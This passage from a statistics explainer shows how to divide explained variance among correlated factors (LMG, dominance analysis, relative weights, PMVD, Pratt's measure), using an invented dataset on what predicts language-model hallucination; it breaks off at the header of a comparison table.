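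The alternative is a paraphrase set, in which an analyst writes each question in several versions, from neutral to strongly leading. Every version asks about the same fact, so wording and rarity are uncorrelated by construction. It is hard to keep everything else the same. Messing requires variants of a prompt to keep the same task, content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method. Something else did change in Jung and Gonen's questions about made-up terms, where the wording that drew the most fabrications also left the most room to invent.

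Paraphrase sets work well for estimating a coefficient but less well for estimating a share, because the analyst sets the factor's variance by choosing how many versions are leading and how extreme they are. If half the versions are leading but only one user prompt in fifty is, wording will have a much larger share in the test than in ordinary use.

### Reasoning length

Token counts are easy to collect when the model's reasoning is visible, but different models split text into tokens differently. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) compared ten models in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, so they counted characters instead. To distinguish useful work from dead ends, they also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each reasoning text into a diagram of steps and mark the abandoned attempts. The failed-step fraction is the number of abandoned steps divided by the total number of steps.

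Observational studies of length disagree. *The Illusion of Progress* found that the length of the final answer alone predicts falsehood moderately well. Averaged over three sets of questions, the AUROC for length (the chance that a randomly chosen false answer is longer than a randomly chosen correct one) was 0.67 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.69 for Mistral 7B, where guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy, a method that takes far more computation, samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. It scored 0.77 and 0.73.

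Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, also found that wrong answers tend to be longer. They tested whether their signal, the model's confidence in the first word of its answer, merely tracked length. The correlation between confidence and length ranged from −0.11 to −0.25. They then calculated the partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains after removing the part of each quantity that the answer's correctness predicts. It was close to zero on one benchmark, but stayed near −0.18 for two of the three models on the other. Correctness can therefore account for a correlation on one benchmark but leave most of it unexplained on another.

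These two studies measured the length of answers, which may behave differently from the length of reasoning. *MM-THEBench* (2026) examined reasoning in models that take both images and text. Longer reasoning correlated with more hallucination in some large open models, but less strongly in smaller ones.

Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation*, found almost no correlation between reasoning length and the number of errors (a rank correlation of −0.011). They gave DeepSeek-R1 20 written descriptions of software systems and asked it for diagrams, running each description at three levels of randomness. People marked the errors in the 60 reasoning texts and diagrams. Errors per run averaged 6.2 in the shortest quarter, 7.3 and 8.7 in the middle quarters and 5.9 in the longest. These averages suggest that errors rise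 and then fall as reasoning gets longer, a pattern that a correlation coefficient isn't designed to detect. A sample of 60 also can't rule out a true correlation of around 0.25 in either direction.

In the same study, more complex descriptions were associated with fewer errors (−0.325). Rahmanian and colleagues suggest that a longer description may give the model more explicit information and so leave less for it to invent. Complexity took only 20 different values across the 60 runs, so the evidence is weaker than the number of runs suggests. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that anything that looks like difficulty must increase error.

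### Comparing answers to the same question

Hard questions make models reason for longer and get more answers wrong, so length and error can be correlated without either causing the other. Suppose a model writes about 200 tokens on an easy question and gets 10% of its attempts wrong, but writes about 900 tokens on a hard question and gets 60% wrong. Within each question, its longer attempts are no worse than its shorter ones. Long reasoning will still look six times as error-prone as short reasoning in the pooled data.

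An analyst can remove this difference by asking each question many times. Let Fᵢⱼ be 1 if attempt j at question i is false and 0 otherwise, and let Lᵢⱼ be the length of the reasoning:

Fᵢⱼ = aᵢ + bLᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

The term aᵢ contains everything that is constant for the question, including its difficulty. Averaging over the attempts at question i gives the same equation with averages in place of F, L and e. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves

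Fᵢⱼ − F̄ᵢ = b(Lᵢⱼ − L̄ᵢ) + (eᵢⱼ − ēᵢ)

and aᵢ has disappeared. The coefficient b now depends only on whether the attempts that were long for that question were also more often wrong. The analyst does not need to measure difficulty or even define it.

Feng and colleagues used this method on 300 mathematics and 198 science questions, with 16 attempts at each. Shorter reasoning was associated with higher accuracy for most models on both sets, particularly on the harder mathematics questions. The failed-step fraction was more consistent than length, correlating significantly with accuracy for all ten models on both sets. So difficulty does not explain the whole association between length and error, at least for problems of this kind. On factual questions, which test recall instead, Aijaz and colleagues found that lengthening a model's reasoning slightly increased its reliability.

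Comparing attempts at the same question can estimate the coefficient of reasoning length, but not rarity's share of the blame. A question's rarity is the same on every attempt, so it drops out of the comparison along with difficulty. Wording also drops out unless the attempts use different paraphrases. The method can't use questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, which Feng and colleagues discarded. Many questions about the rarest facts would probably be among those the model always gets wrong.

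Causes that vary between attempts at the same question also remain. Pursuing a failed approach may make a model both write more and be more likely to answer wrongly. Feng and colleagues tested this by editing the reasoning in 240 attempts that had ended in wrong answers. They cut the text off after a failed approach, either kept or removed that approach, and let the model continue from there. Removing the last failed approach raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 from 9.7% to 23.8%, and that of gpt-oss-120B from 16.5% to 27.3%. The failed approaches were evidently causing some of the errors, which someone counting only tokens would have attributed to length.

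They also describe a second test as causal. For each problem, they sampled 64 answers and picked the one with the lowest failed-step fraction, which improved accuracy. But choosing among finished answers does not change how the model produced them, so the improvement shows only that the measure predicts correctness, not that failed steps cause wrong answers.

Zhao and colleagues saw a related pattern when they read the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b on factual questions. At higher settings, the model gave the wrong answer earlier and repeated it more often, frequently with new invented details, and its phrasing moved from tentative to fairly sure. Repeating an early guess would make the reasoning longer and the answer worse, so for factual questions, counting repeated guesses might be more informative than measuring length.

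### What measurement error does to the shares

Software can count reasoning tokens exactly, but rarity and leading wording have to be estimated from proxies and ratings. Random error in measuring a factor shrinks that factor's coefficient and shifts credit to correlated factors that are measured more accurately.

Suppose that nobody has the true rarity values for the invented dataset, and that the analyst uses page views that correlate 0.8 with them, with an error unrelated to anything else. Every correlation involving rarity shrinks by a factor of 0.8. Its correlation with the falsehood rate falls from 0.65 to 0.52, with leading wording from 0.5 to 0.4, and with reasoning length from 0.8 to 0.64. Running the regression again gives:

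| | True rarity | Page views |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of rarity | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Coefficient of leading wording | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Coefficient of reasoning length | 0 | 0.23 |
| R² | 0.49 | 0.44 |

Reasoning length now has the same coefficient as rarity, although its coefficient was zero when the data were exact. This happens because length, like page views, correlates 0.8 with true rarity, so the regression uses both as equally good indicators of the missing variable. A larger sample would make the wrong coefficients more precise but would not correct them.

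Purely random error in the outcome is less harmful. It reduces every factor's correlation with the outcome by the same proportion, so all the coefficients and R² shrink but the relative shares stay the same. A falsehood rate based on only ten attempts per question contains a good deal of this error.

An analyst can check for the problem by measuring a factor in more than one way. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026), a study of research interviews, used a language model to label several features of each response and regressed a measure of quality on the labels. It then repeated the labelling with Gemini 3.1 Pro and with GPT-5.4 under different instructions. Relevance to the research question was the strongest predictor each time.

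The study also used SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation). This method adds random error to a factor in steps, records how the coefficients change, and extends the trend backwards to estimate what they would be with no error. It needs an estimate of the size of the original error, usually from repeated measurements or a human-labelled subset. Relabelling with a second language model won't reveal mistakes that both models make.

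### The variance inflation factor

Even with perfect measurements, correlated factors make coefficients less precise. The variance inflation factor, or VIF, measures by how much. To calculate it for factor j, one regresses that factor on all the others, takes the resulting R²ⱼ and computes

VIFⱼ = 1 / (1 − R²ⱼ)

The VIF is calculated from the factors alone, without the outcome. If the other factors can't predict factor j at all, R²ⱼ is 0 and the VIF is 1. If they explain 90% of its variance, the VIF is 10.

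For standardised factors and n questions, the variance of an estimated coefficient is approximately

Var(bⱼ) = (σ² / n) × VIFⱼ

where σ² is the error variance of the main regression, 0.51 in the invented dataset. The standard error is the square root of this, so it grows with the square root of the VIF. In the invented dataset, leading wording and reasoning length together predict 67.9% of the variance in rarity, which gives a VIF of 1 / 0.321 = 3.11.

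| Factor | R²ⱼ | VIF | Standard error multiplied by | Standard error, 100 questions | Standard error, 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity | 0.679 | 3.11 | 1.76 | 0.13 | 0.040 |
| Leading wording | 0.25 | 1.33 | 1.15 | 0.08 | 0.026 |
| Reasoning length | 0.64 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.12 | 0.038 |

A VIF of 3.11 for rarity means the analyst needs 3.11 times as many questions to estimate its coefficient with the same precision as if rarity were uncorrelated with the other factors. With 100 questions, a typical 95% interval for the coefficient of reasoning length would run from about −0.23 to 0.23, which is too wide to distinguish a harmless factor from a fairly important one. With 1,000 questions, it would narrow to about −0.07 to 0.07.

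Analysts often treat a VIF above 5 as a warning and one above 10 as serious. These cutoffs don't account for sample size, so they alone can't show whether an estimate is precise enough. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) separates the effect of collinearity from that of sample size and shows that a coefficient's variance grows without limit as R²ⱼ approaches 1. When R²ⱼ is close to 1, even a dataset that is large by ordinary standards can be too small to give a precise estimate.

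Several studies of language models report low variance inflation factors (VIFs). Houghton and colleagues found VIFs between 1.07 and 1.13 for the frequency and predictability of their phrases. No VIF exceeded 5 in Chang and Bergen's regressions, despite a correlation of −0.64 between a word's frequency and how concrete its meaning is. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025), which related the design of models to how closely their representations match people's, also reported VIFs below the usual thresholds.

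VIFs are much higher when two factors measure nearly the same thing. *FakeSpotter* (2026), a tool for detecting misinformation, uses 19 features of a text, one of which had a VIF close to 80. *Discourse Context Predictability Effects in Hindi Word Order* (Ranjan, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) predicted which word order a Hindi writer had chosen. Two of its predictors, with VIFs of 242 and 244, measured how improbable a sentence was under a small language model before and after the model had adapted to the preceding sentence.

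With 72,833 comparisons, Ranjan and colleagues could still estimate both coefficients, at −0.14 and −0.13. They then removed the unadapted score and one other predictor, which brought every VIF below 6. The coefficient of the adapted score became −0.28, roughly the sum of the previous two, and its standard error fell from 0.016 to 0.0024. R² barely changed, from 0.707 to 0.706. In a subset of 1,353 comparisons, where the VIFs were above 100, the two near-duplicates had coefficients of 1.21 and −1.50. Large coefficients of opposite sign are a common symptom of collinearity, so it would be unwise to read these as two strong and opposite influences.

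A low VIF does not make the division of variance unique, because the VIF measures how precisely the data determine the coefficients and does not show how to divide the mixed term. With only rarity and leading wording in the invented regression, both VIFs are 1.33, too low to cause concern, yet rarity's credit falls by more than half if it enters second rather than first.

A low VIF also does not guarantee that a factor's coefficient will resemble its simple relation to the outcome. In one of Houghton and colleagues' analyses, the coefficient of frequency was −0.09 when predictability was left out of the regression and 0.05 when it was included, although the VIF was 1.10. Neither coefficient was clearly different from zero. *Samples, Sources, Space* (2026), a machine-learning study of brain tissue with no VIF above 1.92, adds that VIFs do not test whether adding up the factors' effects is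 the right model.

### Remedies that change the question

When VIFs are high, analysts may drop a factor, shrink the coefficients, combine the factors or remove their overlap. Each of these methods makes the estimates more stable, but they no longer estimate the original coefficients. The table shows the results of applying some of these methods to the exact correlations of the invented dataset, so none of the differences come from sampling error.

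| Method | Rarity | Leading wording | Reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three factors | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Drop reasoning length | 0.50 | 0.30 | – |
| Drop rarity | – | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Ridge regression | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Residualise the others on rarity | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0 |

When a factor is dropped, the remaining coefficients absorb whatever part of its effect the remaining factors can predict. This is harmless if the dropped factor had a coefficient of zero, as reasoning length does here. Dropping rarity raises the coefficient of reasoning length from 0 to 0.36, but R² falls only from 0.49 to 0.41, so the worse model may still seem acceptable. Analysts often remove the factor with the highest VIF, which here would be rarity, the factor with the largest coefficient of the three. Dropping a factor was more reasonable for Ranjan and colleagues, because their two scores were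 versions of the same quantity.

Ridge regression keeps all the factors but penalises large coefficients. It minimises

average squared error + k × (sum of the squared coefficients)

where the analyst chooses k, usually by testing how well the results predict new data. The figures in the table use a fairly heavy penalty of k = 0.5. The penalty makes it cheaper to spread a given prediction over several correlated factors than to load it onto one, so reasoning length receives 0.13 despite contributing nothing of its own. *Persuasion Index* uses this method to stabilise its coefficients. *FakeSpotter* uses the elastic net, which adds a penalty on the coefficients' absolute size and can set some of them to exactly zero. Both methods are sensible for prediction. For blame they are riskier, since the coefficients depend partly on the penalty.

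Principal component analysis replaces the factors with uncorrelated blends of them. The first component is the blend with the greatest variance, and each later one captures as much of the remaining variance as possible. In the invented dataset, the first component is 0.63 × rarity + 0.48 × leading wording + 0.61 × reasoning length. It contains 72% of the variance of the three factors and explains 46% of the variance in the falsehood rate, almost all of the 49% that the three factors explain together. Because the components are uncorrelated, each has a unique share of the explained variance. But a developer who knows these shares still doesn't know whether to add documents, rewrite prompts or shorten the reasoning. Reasoning length also has the second-largest weight in the blend, because the weights depend only on how the factors vary together and not on the falsehood rate.

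Residualising means regressing one factor on another and keeping only the part the other can't predict. The residualised factor is uncorrelated with the one it was regressed on, so the mixed term is zero and the explained variance can be divided between the two. As a check, Chang and Bergen removed from each of their predictors the part that word frequency could account for, and found that every coefficient kept its sign.

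How residualising divides the credit depends on which factor the analyst puts first. Residualising leading wording on rarity gives the same credits as entering rarity first, and swapping the two factors gives the credits of the opposite order. Timing is a good reason to put rarity before reasoning length, but the analyst needs some other reason from outside the data to order rarity and leading wording.

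## Dividing explained variance among the factors

If nothing outside the data settles the order of entry, the usual approach is to calculate R² for every subset of the factors and apply a fixed rule to the results. For the invented dataset, the subsets give:

| Factors in the regression | R² |
|---|---|
| Rarity | 0.4225 |
| Leading wording | 0.3025 |
| Reasoning length | 0.2704 |
| Rarity and leading wording | 0.49 |
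| Rarity and reasoning length | 0.4225 |
| Leading wording and reasoning length | 0.4096 |
| All three | 0.49 |

Reasoning length adds nothing to the explained variance once rarity is in the regression, but it adds 0.1071 when leading wording is the only other factor. The rules in common use assign reasoning length between 0% and 22% of the explained variance.

### Four criteria for a division

In her 2007 paper, Grömping sets out four criteria that statisticians have asked a division of R² to meet, though they seldom list them explicitly:

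- Proper decomposition: the shares add up to R².
- Non-negativity: no share is below zero.
- Exclusion: a factor with a zero coefficient receives a zero share.
- Inclusion: a factor with a nonzero coefficient receives a nonzero share.

Squared correlations fail the first criterion because they double count. Squared coefficients also fail it, adding up to only 0.34 in the invented dataset. Barry Feldman, who devised PMVD, treated all four criteria as strict requirements. Grömping considers only the first two indispensable and thinks exclusion can be unreasonable when the question is about causes. She also suspects that any sensible method meeting the first two will automatically meet inclusion.

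Clouvel, Iooss and Chabridon (2025), in *Importance measures with dependent inputs*, mention a fifth criterion, grouping, which requires the shares of highly correlated factors to be nearly equal. No method can satisfy both grouping and exclusion. If two factors are almost copies of each other and have coefficients of 0.5 and 0, exclusion gives the second factor nothing, whereas grouping gives it almost half of the variance they explain. The analyst's choice of method therefore affects which of these shares the second factor receives.

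### Unique and shared variance

The simplest calculation removes one factor from the full regression and records how far R² falls. This is the factor's unique contribution:

Unique(rarity) = R²(all) − R²(wording, length) = 0.49 − 0.4096 = 0.0804

The same subtraction gives 0.0675 for leading wording and 0 for reasoning length. The unique contributions add up to only 0.1479 of the 0.49, so they don't divide all of R² among the factors.

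Commonality analysis, which dates from the 1960s, also accounts for the rest. It splits R² into one piece for each factor and one for each combination of factors. To find the piece that belongs to rarity and leading wording together, the analyst removes both of them. R² falls from 0.49 to 0.2704, a loss of 0.2196. The two unique contributions explain 0.0804 and 0.0675 of this loss, and the other 0.0717 is variance that either factor could supply but reasoning length could not:

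Shared(rarity, wording) = R²(all) − R²(length) − Unique(rarity) − Unique(wording)

The other pairs work the same way, and whatever then remains is the piece that all three factors could supply.

| Piece | Variance | Percentage of R² |
|---|---|---|
| Only rarity | 0.0804 | 16.4% |
| Only leading wording | 0.0675 | 13.8% |
| Only reasoning length | 0 | 0% |
| Rarity or leading wording | 0.0717 | 14.6% |
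| Rarity or reasoning length | 0.1071 | 21.9% |
| Leading wording or reasoning length | 0 | 0% |
| Any of the three | 0.1633 | 33.3% |

About 70% of the explained variance is shared. The table also divides the 0.2704 that reasoning length explains by itself into 0.1071 shared with rarity only and 0.1633 shared with both other factors, so rarity could account for all of it.

Commonality analysis leaves the shared pieces undivided, which makes it the most cautious of the methods here. The cost is that the number of pieces grows quickly. Three factors give seven pieces, five give 31 and ten give 1,023. Nathans and colleagues admit that pieces shared by many factors are hard to interpret, but they think the attempt can be worthwhile because it shows which factors operate together. Grömping sees less value in it. She thinks the effort would be better spent on improving the model. For three factors,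 though, seven numbers are little trouble, and they show how much of any later division depends on convention. (Some of the shared pieces can be negative, so they are not always amounts of variance in the ordinary sense.)

### LMG and the average over orders

LMG divides the shared pieces by averaging over every order in which the factors could enter the regression. For factor j among p factors, the formula is

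LMG(j) = (1 / p!) × Σ [R²(S and j) − R²(S)]

The sum runs over all p! orders, and S is the set of factors that come before j in each order. Three factors have six orders, and rarity's gains in them are:

| Order of entry | R² before rarity | R² after rarity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity, wording, length | 0 | 0.4225 | 0.4225 |
| Rarity, length, wording | 0 | 0.4225 | 0.4225 |
| Wording, rarity, length | 0.3025 | 0.49 | 0.1875 |
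| Length, rarity, wording | 0.2704 | 0.4225 | 0.1521 |
| Wording, length, rarity | 0.4096 | 0.49 | 0.0804 |
| Length, wording, rarity | 0.4096 | 0.49 | 0.0804 |

The average gain is 0.2242, which is 45.8% of R². The same calculation gives leading wording 0.1578, or 32.2%, and reasoning length 0.1080, or 22.0%. The three average gains add up to 0.49 because the gains in every order add up to 0.49.

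The seven pieces from commonality analysis give the same result. LMG assigns each factor its own unique piece and an equal part of every piece it shares. For rarity, that is 0.0804 + 0.0717/2 + 0.1071/2 + 0.1633/3 = 0.2242. Reasoning length has no unique piece, so its entire 22.0% share comes from equal splits of variance that rarity could also explain, and LMG therefore fails exclusion.

With only two factors, the average simplifies to

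LMG(1) = β₁² + β₁β₂ρ + ½(β₂² − β₁²)ρ²

Each factor's share includes its squared coefficient and half of the mixed term 2β₁β₂ρ. The last term moves some credit from the factor with the larger coefficient to the other. If reasoning length is left out, rarity gets 0.25 + 0.075 − 0.02 = 0.305, and leading wording gets 0.185. The transfer of 0.02 is small because the correlation is only 0.5. As the correlation approaches 1, the transfer grows until both shares are equal, so LMG satisfies grouping.

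The equal weighting has a justification in game theory. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how the members of a team should split what they earn together when each member's contribution depends on who else has joined. His answer was that each member should get their average contribution over all orders of joining, now called the Shapley value. If the factors are the members and R² is what they earn, each factor's Shapley value is its LMG share.

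Clouvel and colleagues point out that, for any two factors, removing either one from the regression changes the other's share by the same amount, which helps explain why the split might seem fair. With only rarity and leading wording, for example, rarity's share is 0.305 but would be 0.4225 without wording, and wording's share is 0.185 but would be 0.3025 without rarity. Each share is therefore 0.1175 smaller when both factors are included. Shapley called the value an assessment "based on either ignorance or disregard of the social organization of the players", and an analyst who doesn't know the causal relations among the factors is in that position.

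### The repeated reinvention of LMG

Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, whose initials give the method its name, proposed the average in a 1980 statistics textbook. The statistician William Kruskal drew attention to it in 1987, although he mainly recommended a variant whose shares don't add up to R². Grömping traces the method's later history. Theil and Chung applied the idea to information instead of variance in 1988. Chevan and Sutherland extended it to other kinds of regression in 1991 and called it hierarchical partitioning. A year later, John Stufken noticed that their method was the Shapley value. David Budescu introduced dominance analysis in 1993, which produces the same shares as one of its results, and Lipovetsky and Conklin arrived at the method again from game theory in 2001.

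Grömping suggests that the original proposal didn't enter mainstream statistics because it required too much computing for its time and its first justification was quite ad hoc. Researchers in psychology, ecology and marketing then had the same need and met it separately. Studies reporting "general dominance", "independent contributions" from hierarchical partitioning, or "Shapley value regression" shares may therefore all be reporting the same numbers, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the numbers are right.

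### Dominance analysis

Dominance analysis also checks whether the average hides disagreement among the subsets. *Conceptual Introduction to Dominance Analysis* (Luchman, 2024) describes three levels at which one factor can dominate another.

Complete dominance is the strictest form of dominance. Rarity completely dominates leading wording if it gives a higher R² than wording does, whichever other factors are in the regression. Alone, rarity gives an R² of 0.4225 and wording gives 0.3025. With reasoning length added to each regression, R² is 0.4225 for rarity and 0.4096 for wording. Rarity gives the higher R² in both comparisons, but by only 0.013 in the second.

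Conditional dominance compares average gains at each position in the order:

| Factor | Average gain when first | When second | When last | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity | 0.4225 | 0.1698 | 0.0804 | 0.2242 |
| Leading wording | 0.3025 | 0.1034 | 0.0675 | 0.1578 |
| Reasoning length | 0.2704 | 0.0536 | 0 | 0.1080 |

One factor conditionally dominates another if its gain is larger in every column. General dominance requires only a larger LMG share, shown in the final column. Complete dominance implies conditional dominance, which implies general dominance, but the reverse implications do not hold.

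In this dataset, rarity completely dominates leading wording, and leading wording completely dominates reasoning length. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on averaging, though the sizes of the shares do. In other data, a factor may have a larger LMG share than another only because it adds much more explained variance in some subsets and slightly less in others, which the shares alone would not reveal.

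The averages can also hide how uneven a factor's gains are. Reasoning length gains 0.0536 on average when it enters second, but it gains 0.1071 after leading wording and 0 after rarity. The gap is wider in Luchman's example, a regression of fuel economy on three features of cars. The number of carburettors adds 0.179 to R² on average when it enters second, but it adds 0.344 if the regression already includes the type of transmission and 0.014 if it already includes the number of cylinders.

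Grömping is wary of the more detailed comparisons for the same reason she is wary of commonality analysis. She still recommends one supplement to LMG, the difference between what a factor explains alone and its LMG share. For reasoning length this is 0.2704 − 0.1080 = 0.1624, a sign that most of its apparent explanatory power overlaps with that of other factors.

### Relative weights

LMG requires R² for every subset of factors, which means 2ᵖ − 1 regressions for p factors. Three factors need only 7 regressions, and 15 need 32,767, which is manageable on a modern computer, but the number roughly doubles with each added factor. In *Johnson indices in the context of linear regression with high-dimensional dependent inputs*, Clouvel, Iooss and Chabridon (2025) describe a calculation with about 2,000 correlated inputs, which estimates the neutrons reaching a nuclear reactor's vessel. LMG is computationally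 infeasible for a problem that large.

Relative weights, which J. W. Johnson published in 2000, avoid the subsets by replacing the factors with uncorrelated stand-ins. Each stand-in is a blend of the factors that stays as close as possible to one of them. If X is the table of standardised factors and C is their correlation matrix, the stand-ins are

Z = X C^(−1/2)

This set has a smaller total squared difference from the original factors than any other set of uncorrelated variables that can be made from them. The stand-in for rarity has a correlation of 0.87 with rarity. The table gives the squared correlations for the invented dataset.

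| | Stand-in for rarity | Stand-in for wording | Stand-in for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity | 0.7564 | 0.0553 | 0.1883 |
| Leading wording | 0.0553 | 0.9186 | 0.0261 |
| Reasoning length | 0.1883 | 0.0261 | 0.7856 |
| Falsehood rate | 0.2554 | 0.1641 | 0.0704 |

Because the stand-ins are uncorrelated, the bottom row divides R² without any mixed term. The remaining task is to pass this credit back to the original factors. Johnson's rule gives each factor a part of each stand-in's credit equal to the squared correlation between them:

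Relative weight of rarity = 0.7564 × 0.2554 + 0.0553 × 0.1641 + 0.1883 × 0.0704 = 0.2156

That is 44.0% of R². Leading wording gets 34.0% and reasoning length gets 22.0%. All three shares are within two percentage points of their LMG values. The fractions used to divide each stand-in's credit among the factors add up to 1, so all of the credit returns to the factors.

Each stand-in mostly resembles one factor, whereas the first principal component blends all three. Nathans and colleagues call the stand-ins principal components, but the two are not interchangeable. When Chang and Chen (2025) used principal components in Johnson's calculation in *Understanding and Using the Relative Importance Measures Based on Orthogonalization and Reallocation*, the rankings had almost no relation to LMG's.

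Fabbris proposed this method in 1980 and Genizi proposed it again in 1993, both before Johnson did. An older version skips the final step and gives each factor all of its stand-in's credit, which here would be 52.1%, 33.5% and 14.4%. Gibson suggested that version in 1962, R. M. Johnson (a different Johnson) in 1966, and Zuber and Strimmer in 2011 under the name CAR scores. That version's weakness is that a stand-in can represent its factor poorly when correlations are high.

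### Whether relative weights have a valid derivation

D. Roland Thomas, Bruno Zumbo and two co-authors argued in 2014 that relative weights are theoretically flawed and that researchers should stop using them. Chang and Chen trace the objection to Johnson's final step, which divides each stand-in's credit among the factors. Because a stand-in is a weighted sum of the factors, this is again a problem of dividing variance among correlated causes. Johnson avoided collinearity by using regressions that predict each factor from the stand-ins, but it isn't obvious that these show how much each factor contributed to a stand-in.

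Defenders of Johnson's method usually point out that its results come close to LMG's. Thomas and his co-authors had themselves proved that the two methods give identical shares for two factors. Grömping prefers LMG where feasible, but thinks the outright condemnation of Johnson's method is excessive and rests on an assumption that he had made a naive oversight.

Some of the earlier evidence that relative weights are close to LMG was weaker than it seemed. Chang and Chen obtained the code behind an influential 2004 simulation and found that it could generate correlation matrices that no real data could have, and that it covered only a narrow range of the possible ones. Their own simulations sampled correlation patterns much more evenly for 3 to 10 factors, with R² set to 0.8. Relative weights typically differed from LMG by about 0.02 with three factors and 0.01 with ten. The rankings agreed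 well, with a Kendall's tau (a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones) of 0.94 for three factors and 0.88 for ten.

In three tests with ten inputs and an R² of about 0.3, Clouvel and colleagues also found that the reported shares differed only slightly from LMG, by at most about 0.003. But a difference of that size can be a fifth of the share itself when the share is among the smallest.

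The approximation gets worse when all the factors share a strong common component. Every stand-in then correlates about equally with every factor, so Johnson's rule pulls the shares towards their average. Chang and Chen call this the levelling problem. In a dataset of 324 job-performance ratings with seven factors, LMG gave the strongest factor 21.3% of R² and the weakest 9.9%, while relative weights gave them 19.1% and 10.6%.

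An older rule, which Green, Carroll and DeSarbo proposed in 1978, reassigns credit from the stand-ins to the factors by regressing the stand-ins on the factors. Grömping considers it flawed, but Chang and Chen found that it came closer to LMG than relative weights did when the common component was strong and the variance inflation factors were moderate. For the invented dataset, the 1978 rule gives 46.6%, 32.8% and 20.6%, which is no further from LMG than Johnson's weights.

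These results support relative weights as a fast approximation to LMG, but they do not supply the missing derivation. If LMG's equal splits are the wrong convention for a question, a close approximation to them is wrong too. With three factors, the approximation is unnecessary.

### PMVD and its weighted orders

Feldman designed PMVD to satisfy all four criteria. It averages the same gains as LMG but gives some orders more weight than others. An order's weight is proportional to

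L = Π 1 / (R²(all) − R²(factors entered so far))

with one term for each step except the last. The weight is large when the early factors leave little for the later ones to explain.

The zero coefficient of reasoning length has a drastic effect on this formula. If length comes last, rarity and leading wording have already explained everything the regression can explain, and the final term is 1/0. Feldman handled such cases by working out what happens as a coefficient shrinks towards zero. The orders with that factor last take all the weight, and its share goes to zero. PMVD therefore gives reasoning length nothing and divides R² as if only the other two factors had been in the regression:

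| Order | L | Weight | Gain for rarity | Gain for leading wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity, then wording | 1 / (0.49 − 0.4225) = 14.8 | 73.5% | 0.4225 | 0.0675 |
| Wording, then rarity | 1 / (0.49 − 0.3025) = 5.3 | 26.5% | 0.1875 | 0.3025 |

The weighted average is 0.3603 for rarity, or 73.5% of R², and 0.1297 for leading wording, or 26.5%. With two factors, the shares always match the weights, and Grömping shows that PMVD splits the mixed term in proportion to the squared coefficients, here 0.25 to 0.09. Neither result carries over neatly to three or more factors with nonzero coefficients.

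In a real sample, the coefficient of reasoning length would almost never be exactly zero. With 100 questions, an estimate of 0.1 would not be unusual. If the other coefficients stayed the same, PMVD would then give length about 2% of R² and LMG would give it 26%. So the share PMVD assigns does not jump when a coefficient moves slightly away from zero.

PMVD's estimates tend to be less stable in other respects. Grömping simulated 500 samples for each of many combinations of coefficients and correlations among four factors. In the noisiest setting, with 100 observations and an R² of 0.25, PMVD shares varied clearly more than LMG shares when the correlations were positive. PMVD shares varied slightly less in most cases with moderate negative correlations, and very little for factors whose true coefficient was zero. Since rarity, leading wording and reasoning length are all positively correlated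 in the invented dataset, an analyst with a small sample would estimate PMVD's division between rarity and leading wording less precisely than LMG's.

PMVD was patented in the United States, so Grömping's widely used software package offered it only to users in other countries.

### Pratt's measure and the dispute over its axioms

Pratt's measure multiplies each factor's coefficient by its correlation with the outcome:

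Pratt(j) = βⱼ × rⱼ

Rarity gets 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.325, leading wording gets 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.165, and reasoning length gets 0 × 0.52 = 0. These are 66.3%, 33.7% and 0% of R². The products always add up to R² because the measure splits each mixed term equally between its two factors. For rarity, 0.325 is its squared coefficient of 0.25 plus half of the 0.15 mixed term it shares with leading wording.

The psychologist Paul Hoffman proposed the measure in 1960, in a paper on how clinicians make judgements. It soon became controversial because it gives a factor a negative share when the factor's coefficient and correlation have opposite signs. John Pratt revived it in 1987 in "Dividing the Indivisible", where he listed several axioms that a measure of importance should obey and showed that only this one obeys them all. Most of the axioms are uncontroversial, such as that a factor's importance should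 not change when its units change or when a variable of pure noise is added. Two others set Pratt's measure apart from LMG, PMVD and relative weights.

One of Pratt's axioms concerns merging factors. Suppose an analyst scores prompts on three features of leading wording, which have equal coefficients and a correlation of 0.5 with each other. Any reasonable method gives each feature a third of R². The analyst then adds two of the scores and treats the sum as a single factor. The axiom requires the sum to receive two thirds of R² and the remaining feature one third, but LMG gives the sum only 61%.

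Under the other axiom, rewriting a group of factors without losing information should not change the group's importance relative to the rest. Suppose we replace rarity and reasoning length in the invented dataset with their sum and their difference, from which we can recover the original values exactly. Pratt's measure still gives leading wording 33.7%, but its LMG share rises from 32.2% to 37.4%, even though the wording and its relation to the falsehood rate have not changed.

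Grömping rejects both axioms. She finds the rule about merging plausible only for uncorrelated factors, where every method obeys it anyway. When the merged factors are correlated, she argues, that correlation should affect the division. She objects similarly to the rule about rewriting a group, because the new columns have different correlations with the factors outside the group. She thinks people periodically return to Pratt's axioms because they understandably want a theoretical foundation, which the other methods also lack.

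*In defense of Pratt's variable importance axioms* (Thomas, Kwan and Zumbo, 2018) is a direct reply to her. Thomas and Zumbo had already advocated Pratt's measure in 1998, and they attacked relative weights in 2014 as part of the same long disagreement.

The example with the sum and difference gives their side some support. An analyst's choice between two equivalent ways of recording the data seems a poor reason for leading wording to become more important. But a developer who asks about rarity and reasoning length separately usually has no interest in their sum, and can avoid the problem by settling the list of factors before calculating any shares. Negative shares are harder to avoid because they depend on the data. Grömping reports that advocates of the measure treat them as a sign of something abnormal to investigate before drawing conclusions about importance.

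### The methods compared

| Method | Rarity | Leading wording | Reasoning length | Adds up to R² | Never negative | Exclusion | Inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
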